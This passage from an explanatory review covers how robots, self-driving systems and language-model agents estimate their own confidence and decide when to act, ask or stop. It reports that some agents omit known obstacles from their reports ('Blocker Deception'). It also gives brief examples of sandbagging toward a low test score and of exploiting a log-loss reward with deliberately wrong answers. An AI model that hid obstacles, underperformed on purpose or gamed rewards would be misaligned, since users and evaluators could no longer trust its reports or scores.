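Inattentive supervisors also produce misleading data, because a lack of takeovers can mean either that the car is driving well or that the driver has stopped watching. Basich and colleagues assume that the person understands the car well enough to stop it from trying anything it can't do. Suppose instead that 20 percent of a car's manoeuvres are unsafe, but a bored driver notices only half of them. The takeover rate is then 10 percent, low enough to have allowed unsupervised driving in the Amherst simulation. The problem can get worse as the car improves, because a driver who has seen hundreds of good manoeuvres may watch less closely.

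A person's standards can also change over time. A new owner may take over at every junction in the first week and hardly at all by the third month. Basich and colleagues expect most people to settle into stable habits if the car's abilities stay the same. They suggest a training period and standard criteria for intervening. Until a person's habits settle, the early takeovers make the car ask for help more often than it needs to.

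Learned confidence can also change after someone has approved the system. Suppose an inspector finds that the delivery truck gives wet night runs a confidence of 0.7, so a dispatcher with a cut-off of 0.8 would cancel them. After a month of successful runs, the truck gives the same job 0.85 and the dispatcher approves it, although neither the road nor the driving software has changed. The new figure may be more accurate, or the successful runs may have been luck. The permission rule in competence-aware systems catches some of these changes because the car needs permission to use a new level. But it can switch between levels it already has, and add features to its model, without permission. Designers could stop the learning between inspections, but if the truck then encountered a dangerous junction the day after an inspection, its confidence could not fall until the next one.

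## Confidence reported by language models and their agents

A robot usually needs a simulator, a set of checks or a record of takeovers before it can assess itself. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, can give a confidence figure without any of these if a user asks for it. But the figure may have little to do with how often the model is right, so researchers have looked for better ways to get one.

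Most early work dealt with confidence in single answers, such as the name of a capital city. Language models now also work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files or searching the web. Agents' forecasts of whether they will finish a task have so far been much less reliable than the best measures of confidence in single answers.

### Four sources of a confidence value

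A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, with almost no extra computation. But this measures how likely the model was to use those exact words. Suppose a model always gives Canberra as the capital of Australia, but writes "Canberra" 60 percent of the time and "It's Canberra" the other 40 percent. The shorter answer gets a probability of only 0.6, even though the model never names another city. The problem is worse for long answers. A computer program of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a probability of about 0.00004, even if it works perfectly.

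In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true. They measured the model's confidence by the probability it gave to the word "true", which doesn't depend on the length or phrasing of the original answer. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, provided the questions were in the right format.

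Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times. Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the answers vary. If 16 out of 20 answers name Canberra as the capital of Australia, the agreement is 0.8. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) group answers that mean the same thing before measuring how much they vary. Agreement measures only consistency, so a model that has learned a common mistake might name Sydney all 20 times and score 1.0. For agents, repetition also takes a lot of computing time. Twenty attempts at a 15-minute programming task take five hours, and someone then has to work out which of the 20 programs do the same thing.

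The easiest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask it for a percentage, which works even when a company gives users no access to the model's probabilities. The percentage can also reflect whatever the model has just read, such as an error message. But ordinary training does little to ensure that answers given with "90 percent" confidence are right nine times out of ten. The number's meaning is therefore unclear until someone compares it with results, and the number can change with the wording of the request.

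The last source is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, the numbers that its neural network computes while processing a question. Researchers record these numbers for many questions and note which ones the model answered correctly. They then fit a formula that separates the two groups, such as

confidence = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of recorded numbers, w is a list of weights, w·h is the sum of each number times its weight, and b is a constant. The classifier measures how closely the model's activity on a new question resembles its activity on questions it got right. Gu and colleagues' failure detector for robot arms uses the same kind of information.

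This approach requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers marked as correct or incorrect, and it can fail on questions unlike those in the set. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they could answer a question correctly. The models predicted this well on familiar tasks and partly generalized to new ones, but their predictions were less well calibrated on the new tasks.

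### Forecasting a whole task

An agent's confidence in each step isn't enough to forecast whether it will finish a long task, because the result also depends on how well it recovers from mistakes. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps and gets each one right 97 percent of the time. If any mistake makes the task fail, the agent finishes 40 percent of its tasks. If it notices and repairs half its mistakes, it finishes about 64 percent. The agent could therefore be perfectly calibrated on every step and still make bad forecasts for whole tasks.

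In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 single-step Python programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before giving its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

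In a second experiment, each model received nine offers of paid work in a row. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The researchers used tasks that all the models had solved and tasks that all had failed, in equal proportions. On average, accepting every offer would therefore earn nothing, while a perfect forecaster would accept half and earn $4.50. After submitting each program, the model learned whether it was correct. The researchers also instructed it to treat failures as a sign of overconfidence.

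By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half, and its profits rose. Being more selective let it profit from its existing ability to tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones, which hadn't improved. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing. Even at the ninth offer, every model's average forecast was above 50 percent.

The models' decisions fit their forecasts. Barkan and colleagues could predict nearly all of a model's choices by assuming that it accepted an offer whenever its stated percentage was above a cut-off that depended on its profits so far. They take this as evidence that the percentages reflect the beliefs behind the decisions. But each model had to write its percentage immediately before its decision and may have kept the two consistent, which weakens the evidence.

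Their third experiment used 499 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified test. Ten models could each use up to 70 tool calls (such as running a command) per problem, and gave a new forecast after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each problem. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than after the first call. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on problems they didn't solve. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the rest.

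### Forecasts before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended the question "do I know the answer?" to "will I succeed?" They define the second as

P(success) = P(an agent built on model M completes task t, given information I)

A forecast can be based on the task description, the work so far or the finished result. A comparison of the three used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a difficult test in which a typical solution changes 107 lines of code across four files. One agent did the tasks, and separate agents built on the same model made the forecasts. The forecasting agents could read the files but couldn't run the code.

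| Average forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

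The falling forecasts in the middle rows dropped by about the same amount whether the work ended in success or failure. Most of them moved closer to the actual success rate, but a supervisor who stopped every run with a falling forecast would have stopped good and bad runs alike. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, because its ranking score, which measures how well its forecasts separate successes from failures, rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work. That result is based on only 22 successes.

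Claude's forecasts rose during the work in Barkan and colleagues' experiment but fell in this one. The two experiments used different Claude models and tasks of different difficulty. In the first, the model doing the work made the forecasts, while in the second, a separate agent made them and had instructions to look for signs of confusion. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results, so neither trend necessarily holds for agents in general.

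Assigning the same confidence to every task would have scored better than any of the agents' forecasts made before or after the work. The best Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.31 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.5. A designer who knew nothing about the tasks could have assigned 0.5 to all of them and would have scored 0.25. A designer who knew each model's success rate on similar work could have scored about 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, respectively. A fixed value doesn't distinguish between tasks, but the agents barely did so either. Their forecasts before the work had ranking scores of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, where guessing gets 0.5.

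### Reviewing finished work

For all three models, the ranking scores were slightly lower after the work (0.58, 0.51 and 0.55) than before it, even though a finished solution should be easier to judge than a task nobody has started. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, but individual cases suggest a cause. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work, the forecasting agent gave a 45 percent chance of success because the solution required an exact name that it could not look up. The agent that reviewed the finished code found the logic sound and gave an 82 percent chance, but the code failed.

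Kaddour and colleagues tried to counter this by telling the reviewing agent to find bugs before giving its forecast. In a task for a library website, an ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line change an 85 percent chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the change a 25 percent chance. The change failed. Across all the tasks, looking for bugs reduced calibration error from 42 to 30 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

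Looking for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts by 11 points on solutions that worked and 12 points on those that didn't, so it seems only to have made the forecasts more pessimistic. Platt calibration, the curve-fitting correction that also helped the robot arm, reduced the error to 1 percent without any search for bugs. But it leaves the ranking of tasks unchanged, so most of the corrected forecasts would be fairly close to the average success rate of 35 percent. With the other two models, looking for bugs lowered the forecasts more for failures than for successes (by 18 points compared with 5 for Gemini, and 16 compared with 8 for Claude). This suggests that their reviewers found some real faults, although the numbers are again too small to rule out chance.

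Asking several models doesn't protect against a bias they all share. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction about a task's success in 87 percent of cases, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs, they agreed in only 44 percent of cases, and 38 percent of the shared predictions were right. Favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's solutions more highly than Gemini's.

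### Web searches and later tests

Overconfidence also appears outside programming. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports tests on BrowseComp and its Chinese version, in which agents search the web for facts that are hard to find. Halfway through the search, the agents forecast a 77 percent chance of success on average, but they succeeded only 31 percent of the time. The calibration error was 46 percentage points, the same as the gap between these averages. This is possible only if forecasts in practically every range were too high, including the more cautious ones.

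The forecasts predicted failure poorly early in the search but much better near the end. One model, Qwen3.5, showed the same pattern whether it gave its confidence with each search, wrote it after its reasoning or answered a separate question about it. The forecasts probably improve because an agent has little evidence to judge by until it finds a page that contains the answer. A late warning can still stop a user from relying on a wrong answer, but it cannot prevent a wasted search.

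*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (October 2026) describes agents that predicted their own scores on long, specialised tasks and, on average, overestimated them. More information reduced the error, but more reasoning made almost no difference. The agents also rarely turned down help from weaker specialist models, even when they should have answered by themselves, as on a set of astronomy questions.

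In the same tests, repeated runs with identical settings often differed in whether the agent finished. If an agent completes a task in three runs out of five, the best possible forecast is 0.6. That forecast will look too low after a success and too high after a failure. Luck may therefore explain some of the poor ranking in the programming experiments, but it can't explain why the average forecasts were so high, because good and bad luck should roughly cancel out over 100 tasks.

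Kaddour and colleagues tested models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced with more capable ones. Higher success rates can shrink overconfidence even if agents get no better at assessing themselves, since an agent that always forecasts a 73 percent chance of success becomes perfectly calibrated once it completes 73 percent of its tasks. Researchers testing newer agents therefore need to report how well the forecasts separate successes from failures, as well as the average gap between forecast and actual success rates.

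### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

Companies often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and the training makes rewarded answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right then earns 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues report that this kind of training worsens calibration.

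They had the model write a confidence value q after its reasoning, along with its answer, and changed the reward to

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier penalty for a single answer. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.8 earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.64. If the answer's real chance of being correct is p, the average reward works out as

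average reward = p² − (p − q)²

The model maximizes its expected reward by reporting a confidence q equal to p, the probability that its answer is correct. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, if one answer has a 60 percent chance of being correct and another has 30 percent, reporting those probabilities gives an expected reward of 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Reporting 90 percent confidence in the first answer would reduce its expected reward to 0.27.

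The formula also penalises grouping loss, so a model scores better by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones than by reporting its average success rate for every question.

Log loss, another common score, also favours honest probabilities, but its penalty has no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model could exploit it by deliberately giving wrong answers with a confidence near zero. For example, if log loss replaces the Brier penalty, an honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. With the Brier penalty, which Damani and colleagues used, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average and the wrong one still earns 0.

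Their training substantially improved calibration while keeping accuracy high, on the kinds of question used in training and on unfamiliar ones. It also did better than a separate classifier trained to assign confidence values afterwards. The result on unfamiliar questions matters more, because Kadavath and colleagues' trained predictions lost their calibration on such questions.

These experiments covered question answering with known answers. Training an agent the same way would require many complete tasks with known outcomes. Programming tasks often come with automatic tests, but Kaddour and colleagues expect that other kinds of work would need expensive human judgements, or substitute measures that might miss what counts as success.

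More accurate self-assessment could also make a harmful agent more effective. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, where a failed step can lead to detection, so an agent that knows when it will fail is more dangerous. An agent trying to hide its abilities by aiming for a particular low test score would also need to know which questions it could answer. If it were overconfident, it would miss more questions than it intended, and evaluators might notice.

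### Confidence targets in the question

Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), propose changing the instructions in the tests that developers use to compare models. Each question would state a confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being correct is p, the average score for answering is

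p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model with an 80 percent chance of being right would lose an average of 1 point by answering. With a target of 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point and the same model would gain 0.6. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of about 0.67.)

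People set the confidence target here, and the model judges whether each case meets it, so the same model can suit different users without retraining. Someone checking a drug dose might set the target at 0.99, and someone looking for ideas at 0.2. Kalai and colleagues want the target written into the question because model developers are unlikely to agree on a single correct value. Even an arbitrary target allows objective marking if the instructions state it.

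The target does not correct a model's estimate of p. Suppose a model puts its chance of being right at 80 percent when the real chance is 50 percent. With a target of 0.75, answering would gain 0.2 points on average if the estimate were right, but it actually loses 1 point on average. The paid offers in Barkan and colleagues' experiment had the same structure, with a target of 0.5, and models that accepted too many earned less than they could have. The models mostly applied a consistent cut-off, but their estimates were too high. Confidence targets would therefore work better combined with training that makes the estimates more accurate.

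### Obstacles missing from an agent's report

Many users never see a confidence percentage and judge an agent's work from its final message. A message that leaves out a problem can mislead them as much as an inflated percentage would. Suppose an agent can't find the March sales figures, uses February's instead and reports that the accounts are ready. Every sentence in its message might be true, but the user would rely on the accounts more than they should.

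Two models that OpenAI released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, failed to mention obstacles to their work more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in two tests, according to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. They performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests. OpenAI's safety report on the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section headed "Blocker Deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) relays the company's summary that both models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

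Leaving a known problem out of a report is different from overconfidence. An agent that doesn't detect that a file is missing needs better checks or forecasts, whereas one that has run into the problem has the information the user needs but omits it. Better calibration wouldn't necessarily fix the omission, since an agent could estimate its chances of success accurately and still write a misleading message.

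OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding written instructions to Codex, its coding agent. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, Codex also wrote much better checks after being instructed that nothing else would call it back to repair a program. In both cases, designers wrote a general rule about what the agent should report or check, and the agent applied it to work that the designers hadn't seen. A company that builds its own agent on the same models may have to add similar instructions.

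## Thresholds for acting, asking and stopping

A system that has a confidence value needs a rule for using it, usually a threshold below which the system asks for help, hands over control or stops. Designers can fix this threshold even when the system computes its own confidence. For example, they can have the doughnut truck request approval for any run where its confidence is below 0.8. The threshold can also be calculated from the costs of the task or the results of past cases.

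### The cost rule

Suppose that asking the dispatcher costs 1, an error costs 20 and a success costs nothing. If the chance of success is p, going ahead without asking costs 20(1 − p) on average, which is less than 1 only when p is above 0.95. In general, if asking costs A and an error costs E, the truck should act when

p > 1 − A/E

If the penalty for an error is only 4, the threshold falls to 0.75. A truck with a confidence of 0.85 should therefore set off at once if the penalty for losing its doughnuts is 4, but ask first if the penalty for losing medical supplies is 20.

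If a system's confidence is calibrated, people have to specify only these costs. A designer writing rules by hand for 1,024 combinations of conditions would have to choose between acting and asking for each combination, and again for each kind of cargo. Competence-aware systems and confidence targets for language models use the same idea.

As with confidence targets, an overconfident system will act when it should ask. The costs can also be hard to estimate. If the dispatcher gives a wrong answer 10 percent of the time, the expected cost of asking rises to 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3, and the threshold drops to 0.85. Asking also costs more when many systems do it at once, as Waymo's taxis did during the San Francisco power cut. A threshold that suits one truck may be much too high for 500 trucks that share a dispatcher.

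The same calculation applies to stopping. If cancelling a run carries a penalty of 3 and asking carries a penalty of 1, the truck should always ask before cancelling, however low its confidence. Stopping is better when there is no time to wait for an answer or nobody answers, as when a driver does not respond under UN Regulation No. 157.

A system can sometimes ask another machine instead of a person. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that isn't sure what a road sign says and checks its GPS data before alerting the driver. The paper tests nine ways to make classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, reject doubtful answers. These methods helped mainly by turning many wrong answers into rejections, not by producing more right answers. A classifier that rejects everything is never wrong but is useless, so designers still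 have to decide how many rejections they can accept.

*I-CALM* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models. It treats a model's stated confidence as only one input to the decision whether to answer, along with announced payoffs for answering and abstaining. It doesn't assume that a model given these payoffs calculates the expected payoff of each option, so a developer who puts them in a prompt still has to check what the model does with them.

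### One fixed threshold against several computed ones

A system can also derive thresholds from its own mistakes. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) tested this with a simulated car that learned to drive on a busy highway by copying a teacher. The car travelled at 60 miles per hour among slower traffic, and could only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. It started with 300 demonstrations, about a minute of driving, and then paused to ask for another whenever its confidence in its next action was too low.

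The car's software groups similar situations into regions and links each region to an action. A single threshold for all regions may make the car ask needlessly where the right action is obvious, and too rarely where similar situations call for different actions. Chernova and Veloso therefore give each region its own threshold, a solution they had introduced in *Multi-thresholded approach to demonstration selection for interactive robot learning* (2008). The software sets aside some demonstrations, predicts the teacher's action in each and finds its wrong predictions. A region's threshold is the average confidence of the wrong predictions there. If these had confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the threshold would be 0.6. If there were none, the threshold would be 0, and the car would act there without asking.

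The average is a fairly lenient threshold, since a mistake made with a confidence of 0.7 would still pass if the average were 0.6. Chernova and Veloso suggest using the maximum when more caution is needed.

The car also checks for unfamiliar situations, because a classifier can be very confident about something unlike anything in its training data. It asks for help if the distance to the nearest earlier demonstration is more than three times the usual distance between demonstrations. The computer measures the usual distance, but people chose the number three.

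| How the car got its demonstrations | Demonstrations | Time in contact with other cars |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher chose them | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Car asked, one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Car asked, several computed thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher corrected mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Car asked, computed thresholds, and teacher corrected mistakes | 703 | 0% |

The fixed threshold was the best of several that the researchers tried by hand, so the comparison was reasonably fair. Not counting the initial 300 demonstrations, the car with the fixed threshold needed 708, and the car with computed thresholds needed 204.

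The difference in collisions is less convincing. Each test lasted 1,000 time steps, so the figures correspond to 38 and 19 steps in contact with another car, which could come from a few collisions. One of the researchers was the only teacher. The comparison also changed two things at once, because the thresholds were computed instead of set by hand and there were more of them. A designer could in principle have set a threshold for each region by hand, but the number of regions varied between 9 and 41 as the car learned.

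Neither kind of threshold eliminated collisions. The remaining ones typically happened when the car merged too close to another vehicle, after it had stopped asking for help. A confidence threshold can't catch a mistake that the system makes confidently, so the teacher had to correct these mistakes afterwards. Corrections alone also led to a collision-free policy, but the car collided 278 times while learning, compared with 188 times when it could also ask for help.

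Confidence can also be low when there is no danger. If the teacher sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the car can't predict which way the teacher would go, so it keeps asking even though both ways are safe. In other work, Chernova and Veloso addressed this by letting the car's policy include a choice between equally good actions.

### A threshold that falls as trust grows

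A robot's track record can also set its threshold. Roehr and Shi (2010), in *Using a self-confidence measure for a system-initiated switch between autonomy modes*, designed such a rule for a team of lunar robots whose operators can't watch all of them at once. A robot may act by itself only if

self-confidence > 1 − trust

The robot's self-confidence and the operator's trust in it both range from 0 to 1. Self-confidence is the robot's current estimate of its chance of success, based on its experience, the state of its hardware and software, and its progress. Trust starts as the robot's success rate on that kind of task. When trust is 0, the operator controls the robot manually, and when it is 1, the robot is fully autonomous. In between, the robot works alone until its self-confidence falls too low, then asks for help.

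A new robot has little experience, so the formula mixes its success rate with a starting value. Suppose the starting value is 0.5 and the success rate counts fully only after 100 runs. After 40 runs with a 90 percent success rate, trust is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66, and the robot may act when its self-confidence is above 0.34. In Roehr and Shi's simulation, a robot could move to a higher level of autonomy only after 100 runs with a success rate of at least 80 percent.

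This rule can give very different results from the cost rule. With a trust of 0.8, a robot may carry on when it estimates its chance of success at only 25 percent. If that estimate is calibrated, carrying on makes sense only when asking is more than three quarters as bad as failing. Roehr and Shi point out that losing one of 100 identical robots matters less than losing one of five with unique abilities, but their inequality gives both cases the same threshold. A good record also counts twice, since it raises the robot's self-confidence and lowers the threshold for carrying on.

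The test was only a simulation, in which a simulated operator took about a minute to help and failed to solve the problem 10 percent of the time. The simulation also generated the robot's self-confidence, which normally stayed above 0.9 and dropped after random events. The test therefore showed how the switching works, but not whether a real robot would switch at the right times.

### Conformal prediction

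Conformal prediction starts with an error rate that a person chooses and uses past cases to find a threshold that meets it. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, a method for robots that follow written instructions. Suppose a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The robot goes through four steps:

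1. A language model writes four possible actions, labelled A to D, and the software adds E for an action that isn't on the list.
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which action is right, and the software records the probability it gives to each letter.
3. The software makes a set of all the options whose probability is at or above the threshold.
4. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

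To find the threshold, designers collect N past cases and mark the right option in each. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. The software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the chosen error rate. The threshold is 1 minus that score.

For example, suppose that in nine past cases the model gave the right option probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. For an error rate of 20 percent, the threshold comes from the score in position 10 × 0.8 = 8. That score is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.30 to enter the set. If the model now gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both enter the set and the robot asks. If it gives 0.85 to the plastic bowl, only that bowl enters the set and the robot goes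 ahead.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new case is of the same kind as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are sorted. It takes one of the lowest eight places 80 percent of the time, and in those cases the right option is in the set. If the person picks correctly, the robot chooses the right action at least 80 percent of the time.

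This argument doesn't require the model to be calibrated. A poor model gives lower probabilities to the right options, which lowers the threshold, puts more options into each set and makes the robot ask more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had a bias towards certain letters, the robot still chose the right plan 87 percent of the time, but it asked for help in 86 percent of cases instead of 67 percent.

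The guarantee holds only on average across cases. With a threshold of 0.30, a robot whose best option has a probability of 0.35 acts without asking if every other option is below 0.30. Under the cost rule, it would ask unless errors mattered very little, assuming the 0.35 was accurate. Conformal prediction also counts all errors equally, so putting a bottle in the wrong bin is as bad as putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

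Two refinements make the method more practical. The simple guarantee averages over all the sets of past cases designers might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a success rate below the target. To be 99 percent sure of reaching the target with their 400 cases, Ren and colleagues aimed above it. By their formula, a target of 85 percent means aiming for about 89 percent. For tasks with several steps, they scored each past case by its worst step and used one threshold throughout, so that the guarantee applies to the whole plan, not just to each step.

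### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with several simpler methods. Simple Set adds options in order of probability until their total exceeds the target, treating the model's probabilities as accurate. Ensemble Set replaces these probabilities with the model's answers to 20 versions of the prompt. Another method asks the model to list the plausible options, and a fourth asks it to say whether it is certain. With No Help, the robot always carries out the most probable option.

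In simulated tests with ambiguous instructions, such as a request to move "a few blocks", KnowNo came closest overall to the 85 percent target. The methods that relied on the model's own statement did not let users set an error rate. Ensemble Set did well at some levels but took 20 times as much computation, and it sometimes gave the right option a probability of zero.

In the next tests, which used real robots, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, and a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen. To compare the amount of help fairly, the researchers adjusted Simple Set to choose the right plan as often as KnowNo.

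| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, No Help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, No Help | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo asked for help less often while producing plans of the same quality. Without the adjustment, Simple Set would have asked at 87 percent of the sorting steps. But KnowNo still asked at least once in 92 percent of the sorting trials.

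In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76 percent of its tasks, although the target was 85 percent. The guarantee applies to the choice of plan, and it assumes that the robot has an accurate description of the scene and can carry out the plan. A dropped cup doesn't count as an error in the calculation, so the chance of completing a task can be lower than 85 percent.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions by changing the model. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small language model to plan moves in a simulated grid world with six possible actions. Before training, the model was so often confident and wrong that every set included all six actions, and it asked for help at every step. Ordinary training on correct plans cut this to 12.7 percent of steps, with a target of 95 percent correct plans. Adding a penalty whenever the set contained a wrong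 action as well as the right one cut it to 9.7 percent and raised the share of missions planned without any help from 41 to 50 percent.

Most of the improvement therefore came from making the model better at the task. The extra penalty helped more when the target was lower. With a target of 85 percent, it reduced requests from 3.7 to 1 percent of steps, but with a target of 96 percent, it reduced them only from 14.4 to 13.3 percent.

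### When new cases differ from past ones

The argument about ranks works only if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. Suppose designers collect their cases in tidy kitchens and the robot then moves to a cluttered one, where the right option has a probability below 0.30 in 40 percent of cases. The robot will now choose the right action only 60 percent of the time, but the threshold and the promised 80 percent stay the same.

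A shift doesn't always do this much damage. Wang and colleagues tested their model on smaller grids with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, keeping the threshold from the original grids. The model still planned 98 percent of 80 missions correctly and asked at only 6 percent of steps. But the missions were of the same four kinds as before, and the threshold had been more cautious than necessary on the original grids, where 98.7 percent of plans were correct.

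Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the method after every result. The target error rate α stays fixed, while the error level that the software uses to calculate the threshold changes:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here αₜ is the level for case t, and errₜ is 1 if the right answer was outside the set and 0 otherwise. The step size γ determines how fast the level changes. After an error, the level falls, so later sets include more options and a robot asks more often. After a correct result, it rises slightly. With a target of 0.1 and Gibbs and Candès' step size of 0.005, one error followed by two correct results gives:

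| Case | Level used | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | Error | 0.1000 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.0955 |
| 2 | 0.0955 | Correct | 0.0955 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0960 |
| 3 | 0.0960 | Correct | 0.0960 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0965 |

It takes nine correct results to cancel one error, so the level settles when one case in ten goes wrong, which is the target.

Gibbs and Candès tested this on forecasts of how much share prices would vary from day to day. For the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, forecast ranges with a fixed level missed their 90 percent coverage target badly during the 2008 financial crisis, while ranges with the adaptive level stayed close to it. The adaptive method did well on all 12 stocks they examined.

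They also proved that the average error rate approaches the target in the long run, however the data change. With the settings above, the gap between the two is at most 181/T after T cases. In the worst case, the average error rate could therefore still be 28 percent after 1,000 cases. Guaranteeing that it is within one percentage point of the target takes 18,100 cases, or almost 50 years for a truck that makes one delivery a day.

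A larger step size shortens the wait but makes the level less stable. With a step size of 0.05, 1,900 cases are enough, but three errors in a row lower the level from 0.1 to −0.035. When the level is below zero, the set includes every option, so a robot would ask in at least the next seven cases.

The guarantee also doesn't restrict when errors happen. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that it is weaker than the usual guarantee because it holds only on average over the whole series of cases. A truck could make errors on 2 percent of runs in clear weather and 50 percent in fog, and still average 10 percent if one run in six was foggy. A useless system that asked for help in nine cases out of ten and always failed in the tenth would also meet the target.

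Each update requires knowing whether the right answer was in the set, and a robot working alone often can't find out. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) adapted the method for intermittent feedback. They divide the size of each update by the probability of getting feedback, so if feedback arrives in a tenth of cases, each piece counts ten times as much. The same long-run guarantee holds, but the updates are more erratic and can make the robot much too cautious for a while.

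Zhao and colleagues tried this on a robot arm that had learned to wipe away a line with straight strokes. When the person guiding it switched to a zigzag, the arm's predictions no longer matched the person's movements, so its uncertainty grew and it asked for more demonstrations. It learned the new movement faster than with an earlier method, which measures how much several copies of a policy disagree. Those copies had all learned from the old demonstrations, so they could agree and still be wrong about what the person now wanted. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds over the long run, while a robot's job usually ends much sooner.

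### When coding agents stop to ask

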